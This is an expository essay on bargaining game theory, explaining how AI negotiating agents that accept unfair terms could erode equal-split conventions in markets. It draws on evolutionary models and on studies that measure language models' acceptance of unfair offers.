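# How a minority of exploitable agents can destabilize fairness conventions in a population

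## Fair-division conventions and what makes an agent exploitable

In game theory, a convention is a pattern of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it. Fairness conventions govern how people divide a gain that they can only make together, such as the profit on a sale or the proceeds of a joint project. The most familiar one is an equal split. It can last even among people who don't care about equality, as long as anyone who asks for more than half is usually refused and ends up with less than half.

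Agents that give way weaken this protection. In an online market for used bicycles, suppose a seller would accept as little as $100 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $200, so a sale at any price in between gives them $100 of gain to share. Most people in this market settle at about $150. Then some sellers let AI agents haggle for them, and these agents, instructed to close the sale, accept $130. A buyer who meets one of them keeps $70 of the gain instead of $50. The other sellers still refuse $130, so a buyer who insists on that price with them gets no bicycle. Whether buyers should now open at $130, and whether the $150 habit will survive if many of them do, depends on how firmly the habit was established, how far the agents give way, how many of them there are, and how reliably everyone else refuses.

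### Two games of division

Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, described two approaches to bargaining theory. The first starts from axioms that a solution should satisfy and deduces the only outcome that fits them. The second models the negotiation as a non-cooperative game, in which each player chooses a move alone. The Nash demand game takes the second approach. Two players each demand a share of a pie. If the demands total no more than the whole pie, both players get what they asked for; otherwise both get nothing.

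*Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (O'Connor, 2019) uses a small version with a pie of 10 and three possible demands. Each cell gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| | Player 2 asks 3 | Player 2 asks 5 | Player 2 asks 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 asks 3** | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | 3, 7 |
| **Player 1 asks 5** | 5, 3 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 asks 7** | 7, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

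The Nash equilibria are the three cells where the demands add up to exactly 10 (3 and 7, 5 and 5, 7 and 3). In these cells, neither player could do better by changing only their own demand. For instance, the best reply to a player who demands 7 is 3, because demanding 5 or 7 would bring nothing.

The same reasoning applies to every exact division of a pie that players can cut as finely as they like. If one player asks for some share and the other asks for exactly the rest, neither gains by changing their demand alone, since asking for more breaks the deal and leaves them with nothing, while asking for less gets them less. So 60–40 and 99–1 are equilibria, just as 50–50 is. Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999) conclude in *Models and Reality* that asking for half is not irrational, but is no more rational than other demands. The philosopher Elliott Wagner sees no immediate reason to expect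 learning or evolution to settle on the fair division among so many equilibria.

An equal split therefore needs a convention to select it. In the bicycle market, a habit of selling at $130 would be just as self-enforcing as the habit of selling at $150. Buyers would all expect $70 of the gain, so a seller who held out for $50 of it would make no sales.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer names a split of some money and a responder accepts or refuses it. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Responders who care only about money should accept any positive amount, and proposers who know this should offer next to nothing. But in the experiments that O'Connor cites, proposers make fairly high offers and responders turn down low ones, though the details vary between cultures. She describes turning down a low offer as a kind of costly punishment, since the responder gives up money to take money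 from the proposer.

Refusal works differently in the two games. Someone who asks for half in the demand game has already ruled out a deal with anyone who asks for 70%, so they never have to turn down money they have been offered. In the ultimatum game, a responder who refuses a 30% offer gives up money they could have accepted.

In both games, the pie is 1 and the fair share is 1/2. A demand *d* is the share one side asks for, which leaves 1 − *d* for the other; the buyer who insists on $130 has demanded *d* = 0.7. In the population, *e* is the share of exploitable agents and *x* is the share of over-demanders, who ask for more than half. The acceptance curve *p*(*d*) is the chance that an ordinary agent accepts a demand of *d*. A fair refuser demands half and always refuses to take less, so its *p*(*d*) is zero for every *d* above 1/2. An over-demander who meets an ordinary agent earns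 *d* × *p*(*d*) on average, so its payoff depends on how fast acceptance falls as demands rise.

### Stability against newcomers

An equilibrium between two players may not be stable in a whole population. The test in evolutionary game theory is to suppose that nearly everyone follows one strategy and that strategies spread when they earn more, either because their users leave more offspring or because other people copy them. The common strategy is evolutionarily stable if any rare newcomer earns less. A newcomer that does equally well against the common strategy still earns less overall if it does worse against other newcomers of its type than the common strategy does.

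Demanding half is stable in the demand game because a lone newcomer who demands more or less earns less than the rest of the population. Suppose one over-demander with *d* = 0.7 joins 999 fair refusers and everyone meets everyone else once. The demands in each of its meetings add up to 1.2, more than the 1 available, so the over-demander earns nothing. Each fair refuser also earns nothing from its meeting with the over-demander but earns 1/2 in each of the other 998, for an average of 0.4995. A newcomer who demands only 0.3 does better than the over-demander but still earns just 0.3 per meeting. Agents who copy successful strategies would therefore copy neither newcomer.

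Neutral stability is a weaker condition, under which no rare newcomer can earn more than the common strategy, but some may earn as much. Suppose that people in an ultimatum-game population take turns as proposer and responder, and that all of them propose half and reject anything less. A newcomer also proposes half but would accept any offer. Since nobody offers less than half, the newcomer's willingness to accept less never affects the outcome, and the newcomer earns 1/2 like everyone else. Because both types earn the same, their numbers can change by chance, which is called neutral drift.

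### Exploitable relative to what?

A person can accept less than half without being exploited. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposed a way to tell which concessions are dangerous. His example uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Two computer programs play four rounds with access to each other's source code, so each can predict what the other would agree to. They get 12 points each if both always cooperate and 8 each if both always defect.

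Now one program insists on cooperating in three rounds and defecting in one while the other cooperates in all four, for a result of (9, 14). If the other program refuses, the result is (8, 8), which gives it one point less than accepting would. Yudkowsky still considers refusal obviously right, because opponents who could read the code of a program that accepts (9, 14) would never offer it anything better.

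Yudkowsky's definition takes some fair outcome as given. An agent is exploitable relative to that outcome if it accepts any result in which it does worse than fair while its opponent does better. An unexploitable agent can still compromise by accepting less than its fair share, as long as the opponent also gets less than the fair outcome would give it. Suppose the opponent sincerely believes that (11, 13) is fair. Agreeing to that would reward skewed ideas of fairness, but the agent can safely agree to (10, 11). The opponent then gets 11 instead of the 12 it would have got from the fair deal, so a program that only pretended to hold the skewed view would end up worse off. Yudkowsky suggests preparing a descending series of such offers, for example (100, 100), then (98, 99), then (96, 98), and letting negotiations fail only as a last resort.

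The definition does not specify which outcome is fair. Yudkowsky assumes a rule that picks the fair outcome, and calls it "magical", because there is no standard scale for comparing different agents' utilities. Exploitability is therefore always relative to a convention. A seller's agent that accepts $130 is exploitable in a market where the conventional price is $150, but ordinary in one where it is $130.

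He adds that the concession has to leave the other side worse off after counting its other opportunities, which matters directly in markets. Selling someone half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price does no good if they can get the same offer from another seller and end up with all the paperclips they wanted for less money.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses "exploitable" more narrowly. In that paper, a program is unexploitable if it never cooperates when its opponent defects. This is the same idea applied to a single round, with mutual cooperation as the fair point. When one player cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gets 0 instead of 3 and the defector gets 5 instead of 3. Unlike Yudkowsky's version, this definition does not directly apply to a pie with many possible divisions.

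*Cooperative Oracles*, a later post that formalizes his idea, gives each player a set of outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited. The players then settle on an outcome that is in every player's set and that cannot be improved for one player without making another worse off. In one of its examples, a player who refuses to let the opponent come out ahead meets a program that always cooperates and whose set contains every outcome in which it does so. The program cooperates fully in every acceptable outcome, but the other player may cooperate fully, partly or not at all. The procedure does not choose among these outcomes, so a player who cannot be exploited may still exploit the other.

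### Ways of giving way

Yielding agents differ in how much others can take from them. Some always ask for little. An agent with a fixed demand of 0.3 of the pie gets 0.2 less than its fair share when an over-demander asks for 0.7, but no one can take more than that, because at 0.8 the demands clash and both sides get nothing. In the bicycle market, this is a seller's agent with a firm floor of $130. Other agents adapt and take whatever the other side leaves. They get half from someone who asks for half and 0.1 from someone who asks for 0.9, so they set no limit on what the other side can demand.

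An agent that sometimes accepts unfair demands is not necessarily exploitable. A comment under Yudkowsky's post gives an example. If (12, 12) is fair and the opponent insists on (11, 13), the agent can accept with probability 80% and otherwise fall back to (8, 8). The opponent then expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as from the fair deal, and has no reason to insist on more. The agent expects 10.4. Someone replied that this is still exploitation, because the agent does worse and the opponent does not. Here, an agent counts as exploitable only if the opponent gains from the unfairness, so the threshold is 80%. An agent that accepted 90% of the time would give the opponent an expected 12.5 and would be exploitable.

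The table below shows how much a person can expect to get from each type of opponent when dividing a pie of size 1. The acceptance rates in the last row are invented for illustration.

| Opponent | Demand of 0.5 | Demand of 0.7 | Demand of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair refuser | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always asks for 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Takes whatever is left | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Accepts 0.7 in 60% of cases and 0.9 in 20% | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

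The column for a demand of 0.5 has the same value in every row, so people who only ever ask for half can't tell from their earnings which of these opponents they have been meeting. Only tests with unfair demands can establish which type a given AI agent is.

### Why a few yielding agents might matter

The comment thread under Yudkowsky's post also contains the puzzle about populations. In one comment's scenario, any two agents may meet, each states the set of bargains it would accept, and they get the best outcome common to both sets. Most agents hold to the usual fair point, but a few would accept a worse one. According to the comment, if agents lose nothing by over-claiming when they meet the majority, even a single exploitable agent gives everyone a private reason to claim more. But when two agents who have both raised their claims meet, they destroy a lot of value.

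A rule that another commenter proposed shows how this could happen. Under that rule, each player receives what the *other* considers that player's fair share. Suppose over-demanders claim 0.7, and 1% of the population concede it to them but give half to anyone who claims half. In a population that is otherwise fair, an over-demander receives 0.5 from ordinary agents and 0.7 from the yielding 1%. That averages 0.502, against 0.5 for someone who claims half. Both types receive 0.3 when they meet an over-demander, so claiming 0.7 remains the better choice however many others have already switched. Once all the ordinary agents have followed their own interest and switched, each averages about 0.304, almost 40% less than when they all claimed half.

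Other participants had already criticised the rule for a related reason. One argued that when an agent gets the same payoff whether it treats the other side well or badly, its behaviour is arbitrary, and the slightest noise or spite can change it. Even a very small penalty for unfair claims would fix that. The argument against a penalty is that it wastes value when two agents honestly disagree about what is fair.

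Another objection to the puzzle was that agents who revise their idea of fairness to suit the population seem trivially exploitable. The reply was that they can revise it in one direction only, claiming more when they expect to meet someone pliable but never accepting less than half. This seems right, and it means that unexploitable agents can bring down a fair convention.

Over-demanders do much worse in the demand game. If only one opponent in a hundred will accept a demand of 0.7, that demand earns 0.007 on average, because the other ninety-nine leave the demander with nothing. Asking for half is still much better. Most real bargaining probably falls between the two cases, with people refusing some unfair demands and accepting others.

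## How stable an equal split is before exploitable agents arrive

In the demand game, a single agent who asks for more than half can't destabilize an equal split, but a large enough group might. How large depends on what other demands are possible, how agents learn and whom they meet. These conditions set the baseline for judging how much damage exploitable agents can do.

### The fair state and its rival

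In the smallest useful model, each player demands 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3 of the pie. Skyrms, in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*, calls these players modest, fair and greedy, and pairs them at random. Modest players are exploitable because they let a greedy player take 2/3, so *e* is their share of the population. Greedy players are over-demanders with *d* = 2/3, and their share is *x*.

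A modest player earns 1/3 from every partner. A greedy player earns 2/3 from modest partners and nothing from anyone else, for an average of (2/3)*e*. A fair player earns 1/2 from everyone except greedy partners, for an average of (1/2)(1 − *x*). Skyrms applies the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average and shrinks if its payoff falls below that average.

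Two outcomes are stable. In one, everyone is fair and earns 1/2. In the other, half the population is modest, half is greedy, and both types earn an average of 1/3. A third of the pie is wasted in this mixed population, because modest pairs ask for too little and greedy pairs ask for too much. Still, nobody would gain by becoming fair, since someone who asked for half would get it from only half of their partners and earn an average of 1/4.

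Each stable outcome has a basin of attraction, the set of starting mixtures from which the population ends up at that outcome. The boundary between the two basins runs through a third equilibrium, with 1/2 modest, 1/3 greedy and 1/6 fair players. All three types earn 1/3 there, but the equilibrium is unstable, so a small push can send the population towards either outcome.

The side of the boundary on which a population starts determines whether fair players take over or die out. Suppose 20% of people are fair and the rest are evenly divided between modest and greedy. Fair players at first earn 0.30, less than the 0.33 that modest players earn, but greedy players earn only 0.27, so their share shrinks. Once it falls below a third of the population, fair players earn the most and eventually take over. If only 10% are fair at the start, with the rest again evenly divided, the greedy share never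 falls below a third and the fair players die out.

An established convention is much further from the boundary. Skyrms proves that a population with more than 70% fair players always becomes entirely fair, because fair players then earn at least 0.35, compared with 1/3 for modest players and at most 0.2 for greedy ones. The same argument works whenever more than two thirds of players are fair. The result holds for any learning rule under which the strategy with the highest payoff grows, not just the replicator dynamics.

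The 70% figure assumes that modest players change their behaviour when they earn less than others. An AI agent with fixed instructions may go on accepting 1/3 however badly it does, so the figure is not a safety margin against such agents.

### How often populations become fair

In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) let players divide ten dimes, with each player asking for any whole number of them. They ran the replicator dynamics from 100,000 random starting mixtures. The last two columns below are calculated from the payoffs.

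| Final demands | Runs | Share of over-demanders, *x* | Average payoff (pie = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone asks for 5 | 62,209 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 and 6 | 27,469 | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| 3 and 7 | 8,801 | 4/7 | 0.3 |
| 2 and 8 | 1,483 | 3/4 | 0.2 |
| 1 and 9 | 38 | 8/9 | 0.1 |

With coarser or finer divisions of the money, between 57% and 63% of starting points led to the equal split. The second most common outcome was always the unequal split closest to it, which for a hundred pennies is 49 and 51. O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, attributes the tendency toward fairness to its efficiency, since every possible pair divides the full amount only when everyone asks for half.

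These percentages describe populations that have no convention yet and could start anywhere. They don't measure how likely an existing convention is to survive, since a population in which nearly everyone asks for half starts deep inside the fair basin. They do show that other outcomes are possible, and that the most likely of them is only slightly unfair.

### Young's model of learning from past deals

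In 1993, the economist Peyton Young published a bargaining model with two populations, such as buyers and sellers. In each round, one buyer and one seller meet. The buyer looks at a random sample from a record of sellers' recent demands, and the seller does the same with buyers' demands. Each then makes the demand that would have earned the most against that sample, though occasionally someone makes a random demand by mistake. The new demands replace the oldest ones in the record.

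Suppose demands in the bicycle market move in steps of 0.05, or $5, and a seller looks at 20 buyers, of whom 17 asked for half of the gain and three asked for 0.55. Judging by this sample, the seller can expect 0.5 × 17/20 = 0.425 from asking for half, but 0.45 from asking for 0.45, because every buyer's demand leaves at least that much. The seller therefore asks for 0.45. If enough sellers see similar samples, buyers will find that they gain more by asking for 0.55, and the convention may move away from an equal split.

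If a person expects a share *x* of partners to demand *d* and the rest to demand half, they do better by yielding once *x* is greater than 2*d* − 1. This threshold is 40% when *d* is 0.7 but only 10% when *d* is 0.55. Small over-demands are harder to resist because a person who yields to them gives up so little.

We can use the same reasoning to find which convention is hardest to leave. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2009), in *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play*, give a formula for the number of errors needed to move from one convention to another. In the demand game, one side yields when the proportion of agents on the other side who ask for more exceeds the fraction of its payoff that it would lose by yielding. The table applies this to steps of 0.05.

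| Convention (buyer–seller) | Sellers who must ask for more before buyers yield | Buyers who must ask for more before sellers yield |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 10% | 10% |
| 55–45 | 9.1% | 11.1% |
| 70–30 | 7.1% | 16.7% |

The side with the larger payoff is easier to move, because conceding 0.05 reduces its payoff by a smaller fraction. Errors therefore push an unequal convention back towards the middle more easily than they push it further out. The hardest convention to leave is the one where a small concession would reduce both sides' payoffs by the same fraction. The product of the two payoffs is also largest there, which makes it the Nash bargaining solution. The model only gets close to this solution because demands come in steps. If the two populations are alike, the solution is an equal split.

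Young proved that as errors become rarer, the population spends nearly all of its time at this convention. This property, called stochastic stability, is a poor guide to what will happen in the next few years. Alexander and Skyrms consider 10,000 people stuck in the outcome where some ask for four dimes and others for six. To escape, 1,334 of the 3,333 people who ask for six would have to try asking for five in the same round. If each experimented 1% of the time, only about 33 would do so in a typical round. For this population to leave the equal split, at least 2,000 people would have to stop asking for half at the same time, because asking for half pays best as long as more than 80% of people do it.

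The long-run advantage of an equal split can also be slight. In the table above, it takes 10% of one side to dislodge a 50–50 convention and 9.1% to dislodge a 55–45 one. A market that had drifted to 55–45 could stay there for a long time.

If the two sides differ, the most stable split may be unequal. For example, if buyers value every extra dollar equally but the value sellers place on money rises only with its square root, the Nash solution gives buyers two thirds of the money. Information also matters, because a few odd demands sway a seller who has seen five deals more easily than one who has seen fifty. Robles (2010), in *Evolution, Bargaining, and Time Preferences*, found that patience acts as a bargaining weight in a version of Young's model, so the more patient side gets more.

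Naidu and colleagues find that being the smaller side also helps, because a given fraction of a small population is more likely to err at once than the same fraction of a large one. By their formula, 100 buyers facing 200 sellers would end up with two thirds of a pie that both sides value in money. O'Connor explains that unequal conventions can also form between recognisable groups whose members are otherwise identical.

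### What kind of mistakes people make

In Young's model, a person who makes an error is as likely to ask for too little as for too much. Naidu and colleagues doubt this, because someone who breaks with a convention usually wants better terms, like an employer who locks out workers for demanding too much. They therefore allow only errors that would benefit the person making them if others went along, and call these intentional. Other models use logit choice, where an error is less likely the more it lowers the person's own payoff.

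Whether this changes the outcome depends partly on the game. In a contract game, both sides get nothing unless they name exactly the same division, so a deal fails even when one side asks for less than the other would give it. The table lists results from *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, by Hwang, Lim and colleagues, and from earlier work, including a 2003 analysis by Binmore, Samuelson and Young. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, and the egalitarian solution gives both sides the same payoff.

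| Errors | Contract game | Nash demand game |
|---|---|---|
| Any demand, all equally likely | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Nash |
| Only higher demands, all equally likely | Nash | Nash |
| Any demand, costly ones rarer | A new "logit" solution | Nash |
| Only higher demands, costly ones rarer | Egalitarian | More equal than Nash |

Naidu and colleagues give an example with three contracts, worth (5, 60), (12, 20) and (36, 1) to the two sides. If errors go in both directions, the most stable contract is (12, 20), which gives each side a third of its best possible payoff. If errors are intentional, the most stable contract is (5, 60), which has the largest product of payoffs.

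The bottom right entry comes from *Positive feedback in coordination games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2018). When errors can go either way, some moves from an equal division to the less equal Nash solution start with mistakes by the side that ends up worse off. Intentional errors rule out those moves, which leaves the population closer to equality.

All of these solutions give each side half if both sides value the money being divided in the same way. The number of errors needed to upset the equal split can still depend on the type of error. In the contract game, if just over a third of sellers mistakenly offered buyers the entire gain, buyers would do best to ask for all of it. If people only err by asking for slightly more than usual, about half of one side must do so before the other side changes what it asks for. Mistaken generosity upsets the equal split less easily in the demand game,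 because buyers who keep asking for half still get it from a seller who would have taken less.

Exploitable agents make the errors that Naidu and colleagues exclude. A person experimenting has little reason to ask for less than the going rate, but a badly instructed sales agent may do so in every deal.

Hwang and colleagues tested how people deviate from best replies. They had 100 participants play a contract game in five sessions of 200 rounds, with ten people on each side. Participants knew their own payoffs but not the other side's, so they couldn't simply apply a fairness norm from outside the laboratory. More than 90% of choices were best replies to the previous round. Of the 1,012 that were not, 844 were attempts to get more, and people deviated more often when they were earning less.

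The theory predicts that this pattern favours the egalitarian solution in the long run. The sessions were too short to test that prediction. Three settled on the Nash solution, one on the egalitarian solution and one on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In three pilot sessions where people could see both sides' payoffs, everyone settled on the egalitarian division within a few rounds. This is some evidence that people bring a fairness norm with them and use it when they can see what an equal outcome would be.

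### Bargainers who think ahead or dislike inequality

Young's bargainers assume that the other side will go on doing what it did recently. Saez-Marti and Weibull (1998), in *Clever agents in Young's evolutionary bargaining model*, add some who think one step further. A clever buyer looks at what other buyers have been asking for, works out how an ordinary seller would respond, and chooses the best reply to that response. If several buyers have recently asked for 0.55, the clever buyer expects sellers to start yielding and asks for 0.55 before most other buyers catch on. (This is a prediction about sellers in general and does not require knowing anything about the particular seller.)

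Saez-Marti and Weibull find that clever agents do better in some cases. But if everyone is equally well informed about past deals, the Nash solution is still the only long-run outcome as errors become rare. Real markets may not meet that condition. For example, a buyer's AI agent might have read every listing, while the seller remembers only five sales.

A dislike of inequality could make a fair convention more secure. Torsell (2026), in *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, models a population in which some people care only about their own share and others also dislike unequal outcomes. Both types bargain repeatedly with the same partner and learn by choosing the best reply to that partner's past demands. Their preferences determine what they demand, but only material payoffs determine which type spreads.

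In one version, the possible demands are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and inequality-averse players value their own share at its size minus a quarter of the gap between the two shares. Getting 0.25 while the partner gets 0.75 is therefore worth 0.125 to them. If a player expects the partner to demand either 0.5 or 0.75, a selfish player should give in and demand 0.25 once the chance of the higher demand exceeds 50%, while an inequality-averse player should keep demanding 0.5 until that chance exceeds about 71%.

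Torsell finds that the inequality-averse type takes over the population under a wide range of evolutionary dynamics, as long as some inequality-averse agents are present at the start. The result depends on how quickly different pairs learn to agree and which division they learn, so it may apply better to colleagues or regular trading partners than to strangers who trade only once. Torsell also cites a 2023 model by Kim and Lee in which inequality aversion evolved if players knew their partner's type, but not reliably if they were uncertain about it.

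### Neighbours and strangers

Most of the models so far pair people at random. Alexander and Skyrms also placed 10,000 people on a square grid and had each play the ten-dime game with their eight nearest neighbours. After every round, each person copied their most successful neighbour if that neighbour had done better. The equal split took over in more than 99.5% of runs, after about 16 rounds on average, compared with 46 under the replicator dynamics. In all the exceptions, fewer than 17 of the 10,000 people asked for half at the start.

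To check that this was due to location and not to the copying rule, they gave every agent new random neighbours each round. The equal split then won only 68% of the time. A gentler copying rule made little difference in either case.

People inside a fair group earn 5 dimes from each of their eight neighbours, for a total of 40. Someone just outside who asks for 6 gets nothing from their three fair neighbours and can earn at most 30 from the other five. The fair players therefore have no reason to copy them, and the group expands. Someone who asks for 9 can do better for a while, earning 45 from five neighbours who each ask for only 1. But then the neighbours start asking for 9 as well, so they get nothing from each other, and the fair group recovers the ground it lost. That recovery depends on the people who ask for 1 changing their demands, which AI agents with fixed behaviour might not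 do.

Neighbours help because fair people then deal mostly with other fair people. Skyrms had earlier built this directly into the three-demand game by making everyone more likely to meet their own type. In his example, when 10% of the population is greedy, a greedy player meets another greedy player 28% of the time. A mix of modest and greedy players is then no longer stable, and every population that starts with some fair players becomes entirely fair.

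D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, ask why greedy people would seek each other out. Greedy people earn nothing together and would rather avoid one another, while modest people earn the same from everyone. When only fair players could favour their own type, the unfair outcome became stable again. Letting greedy players avoid each other to the same degree enlarged its basin of attraction by about 67%, and adding a penalty for being choosy enlarged it by another 13%. D'Arms et al. also question how many real situations resemble the demand game, since people rarely divide things with a referee present.

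Skyrms replies that he claimed only the beginning of an explanation and agrees that it needs independent evidence about who meets whom. He points to the grid model as a case where agents tend to meet others like themselves without anyone arranging it. He also suspects that the unfair outcome would become unstable again if both kinds of selective matching were stronger.

The objection seems right for markets where people can choose their partners. It weakens the case that populations will become fair from any starting point, but it does not change the result that a population with more than 70% fair players stays fair under random matching. An online marketplace is closer to random matching than to a grid, so its convention is probably less protected than one among neighbours.

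### What to record about a real convention

Anyone judging a real convention should first list the other demands people might plausibly make. If buyers in the bicycle market haggle in steps of $20, their smallest over-demand is 0.7, and 40% of them would have to make it before sellers did better by yielding. With steps of $5, 10% would be enough. If buyers and sellers differ in number, patience or access to past prices, an equal split may not be the most stable convention, so it helps to record those differences too.

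The overall error rate is not enough to judge whether noise threatens an equal split, because it doesn't show whether errors are clustered. If 2% of buyers independently ask for 0.55, and each seller looks at 20 buyers, fewer than one in a hundred sellers will see the three such demands needed to make yielding worthwhile. If the same over-demands all occur in one town or one week, sellers there may see them often. Such clusters are likely with many copies of the same AI agent, since they are likely to make the same mistake at the same time. Records should therefore include the size, direction and timing of unusual demands.

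Matching covers whether people deal with neighbours, regular partners or strangers, and whether they can turn down one partner to look for another. The learning rule is harder to observe, but asking people what they looked at before naming a price, and how many deals they saw, helps. Some may copy a friend who did well, while others check recent sales online. If a website lists only completed sales, buyers will see every bicycle that sold for $130 but not the times that price was refused, so they will overestimate how well that demand pays.

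## Measuring how readily AI agents and people accept unfair terms

Whether over-demanding is profitable depends on the acceptance curve, *p*(*d*), which can't be estimated from sales records alone. Researchers have measured this curve for people in ultimatum games and for a few small language models. Tests of the stronger models that people might use as agents mostly report prices or profits, and it is hard to infer the curve from those.

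### How to estimate the curve

In the bicycle market, a tester could play the buyer against a seller's agent. With the same limits as before, $100 and $200, the tester demands 0.7 of the gain by offering $130 and 0.9 by offering $110. The tester makes one offer, which the agent accepts or refuses, then repeats the test with a fresh copy of the agent. After many trials at each price, the tester plots the fraction of offers accepted against *d* to get the curve.

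Everything else has to stay fixed, because an agent with another buyer waiting at $140 will refuse $130 whether or not it is fair. An agent also can't tell that $130 is unfair if it doesn't know the buyer would pay $200. Real sellers seldom know the buyer's limit, so it is worth measuring one curve with the limit disclosed and another with it hidden.

Haggling makes acceptance harder to measure. Suppose an agent selling a bicycle refuses $130 three times and accepts it the fourth time. The buyer still gets the bicycle for $130, so an over-demander cares about the chance that the agent eventually gives in to someone who keeps repeating the same offer. Treating the first refusal as final would make the agent look firmer than it is.

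A small sample may not show whether demanding more than half earns more than asking for half. If an agent accepts a demand of 0.7 in 12 of 20 trials, its true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Demanding 0.7 would then earn between 0.28 and 0.56 on average, while asking for half earns 0.5. With 60 acceptances in 100 trials, the plausible range narrows to about 50–70%, and demanding 0.7 would earn about 0.35 to 0.49 on average, which is less than asking for half.

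But running one prompt a thousand times only measures how a model responds to that wording. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, had language models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and then swapped the order of the two actions in the instructions. This change alone lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. A tester should therefore vary the wording and report how much the curve moves.

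In the ultimatum test in *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered models every unfair whole-dollar split of pots from $5 to $15, 47 in all, and averaged the answers over several wordings. They also induced emotions, either through the prompt or by altering the model's internal activations. Most models refused more often when the induced emotion was sadness or disgust, so the tone of a conversation may also affect how readily an agent accepts unfair offers.

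Some studies reduce the curve to one number. The 2025 paper *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, for example, uses a "switching point", the lowest offer that a model accepts more than half of the time. This is convenient but doesn't show how often an agent accepts a given demand, which an over-demander needs to know. An agent that accepts a demand for 0.7 in 55% of cases and one that accepts it in 95% can have the same switching point, but the demand earns 0.385 on average against the first and 0.665 against the second.

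### People in ultimatum games

The best-known acceptance curve describes people. In his 2003 survey of the field, the economist Colin Camerer reported that responders rarely refuse offers of 40% to 50% of the total, but refuse offers below 20% about half the time. In the notation used here, *p*(*d*) is close to 1 for demands up to 0.6 and around 0.5 for demands above 0.8.

The rate at which people accept a given offer differs between societies. Joseph Henrich and colleagues compared 15 small-scale societies in a 2001 paper. Machiguenga proposers in the Peruvian Amazon offered only about a quarter of the total on average, and almost nobody refused. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people refused offers of more than half. Since exploitability is relative to a convention, a Machiguenga responder who accepts a quarter isn't obviously exploitable.

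Averages across many experiments are easier to find than full curves, but different patterns of behavior can produce the same averages. Bin Tareaf uses a mean offer of 40% and an overall refusal rate of 16% as the human benchmark. Half of the proposers might offer 50%, which everyone accepts, while the other half offer 30% and are refused 32% of the time. Or every proposer might offer 40% and be refused 16% of the time. Both cases fit the averages, but only the first shows how often people refuse a demand of 0.7, which leaves them 30%. The experiments behind these averages also relied mostly on university students in Europe, North America and Israel.

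People may respond differently to an offer that comes from an AI agent. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged how appropriate it was to refuse offers of various sizes from a language model acting on another person's behalf. Their judgements show what people think a responder should do, which could differ from what they would do with their own money at stake.

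### Small language models given fixed offers

Bin Tareaf comes closest to measuring acceptance curves for AI. He tested twelve language models, all small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, in an ultimatum game with 100 points to divide. At first the same model played both proposer and responder, but most models never made offers between 30 and 40 points, the range he most wanted to test. He therefore presented responders with nine fixed offers from 10 to 50 points, with twenty games at each.

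He ran the schedule twice, once in the ordinary version, where refusing earned nothing, and once with refusing earning the responder 40 points. In the second version, a responder who wanted the most points should have refused an offer of 37 and accepted anything above 40. The table gives the approximate offer at which some of the models switched from refusing to accepting.

| Model | Refusing pays 0 | Refusing pays 40 |
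|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 25 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 50 | 45 |
| Qwen3-32B | No threshold | 30 |
| Qwen3-8B | Accepts everything | Accepts everything |

The middle column matters most. Someone bargaining with Qwen3-14B could demand a share of up to about 0.75 and usually get it. Only Mistral's threshold is near one half, the share a fair refuser would insist on. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, including one of 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40.

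Two other models, Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma-2, refused nearly every offer in the ordinary game. Nobody could exploit them, but they wouldn't help sustain a fair convention either, because people dealing with them would have no reason to offer an equal split rather than an unfair one.

When refusing paid 40, the only model that placed its threshold correctly was also the only one trained to reason at length before answering. It refused offers up to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted 40 and above. Good judgement about payoffs doesn't necessarily protect an agent from exploitation, because it favours accepting any positive offer when refusing pays nothing.

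A model that accepts unfair offers can also demand too much itself. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer as a responder, but as a proposer it offered only 22 points on average, a demand of 0.78. In a market made up of such agents, every agent would be both exploitable and over-demanding.

### Project Deal

The most realistic evidence comes from *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents traded real belongings. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a budget of $100. Its language model, Claude, interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat system without consulting anyone.

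Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Employees exchanged actual goods according to the deals made in one all-Opus market, where agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

People with an Opus agent got better prices. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These estimates come from 782 deals across the four markets. The differences are fairly large relative to the median price of $12.

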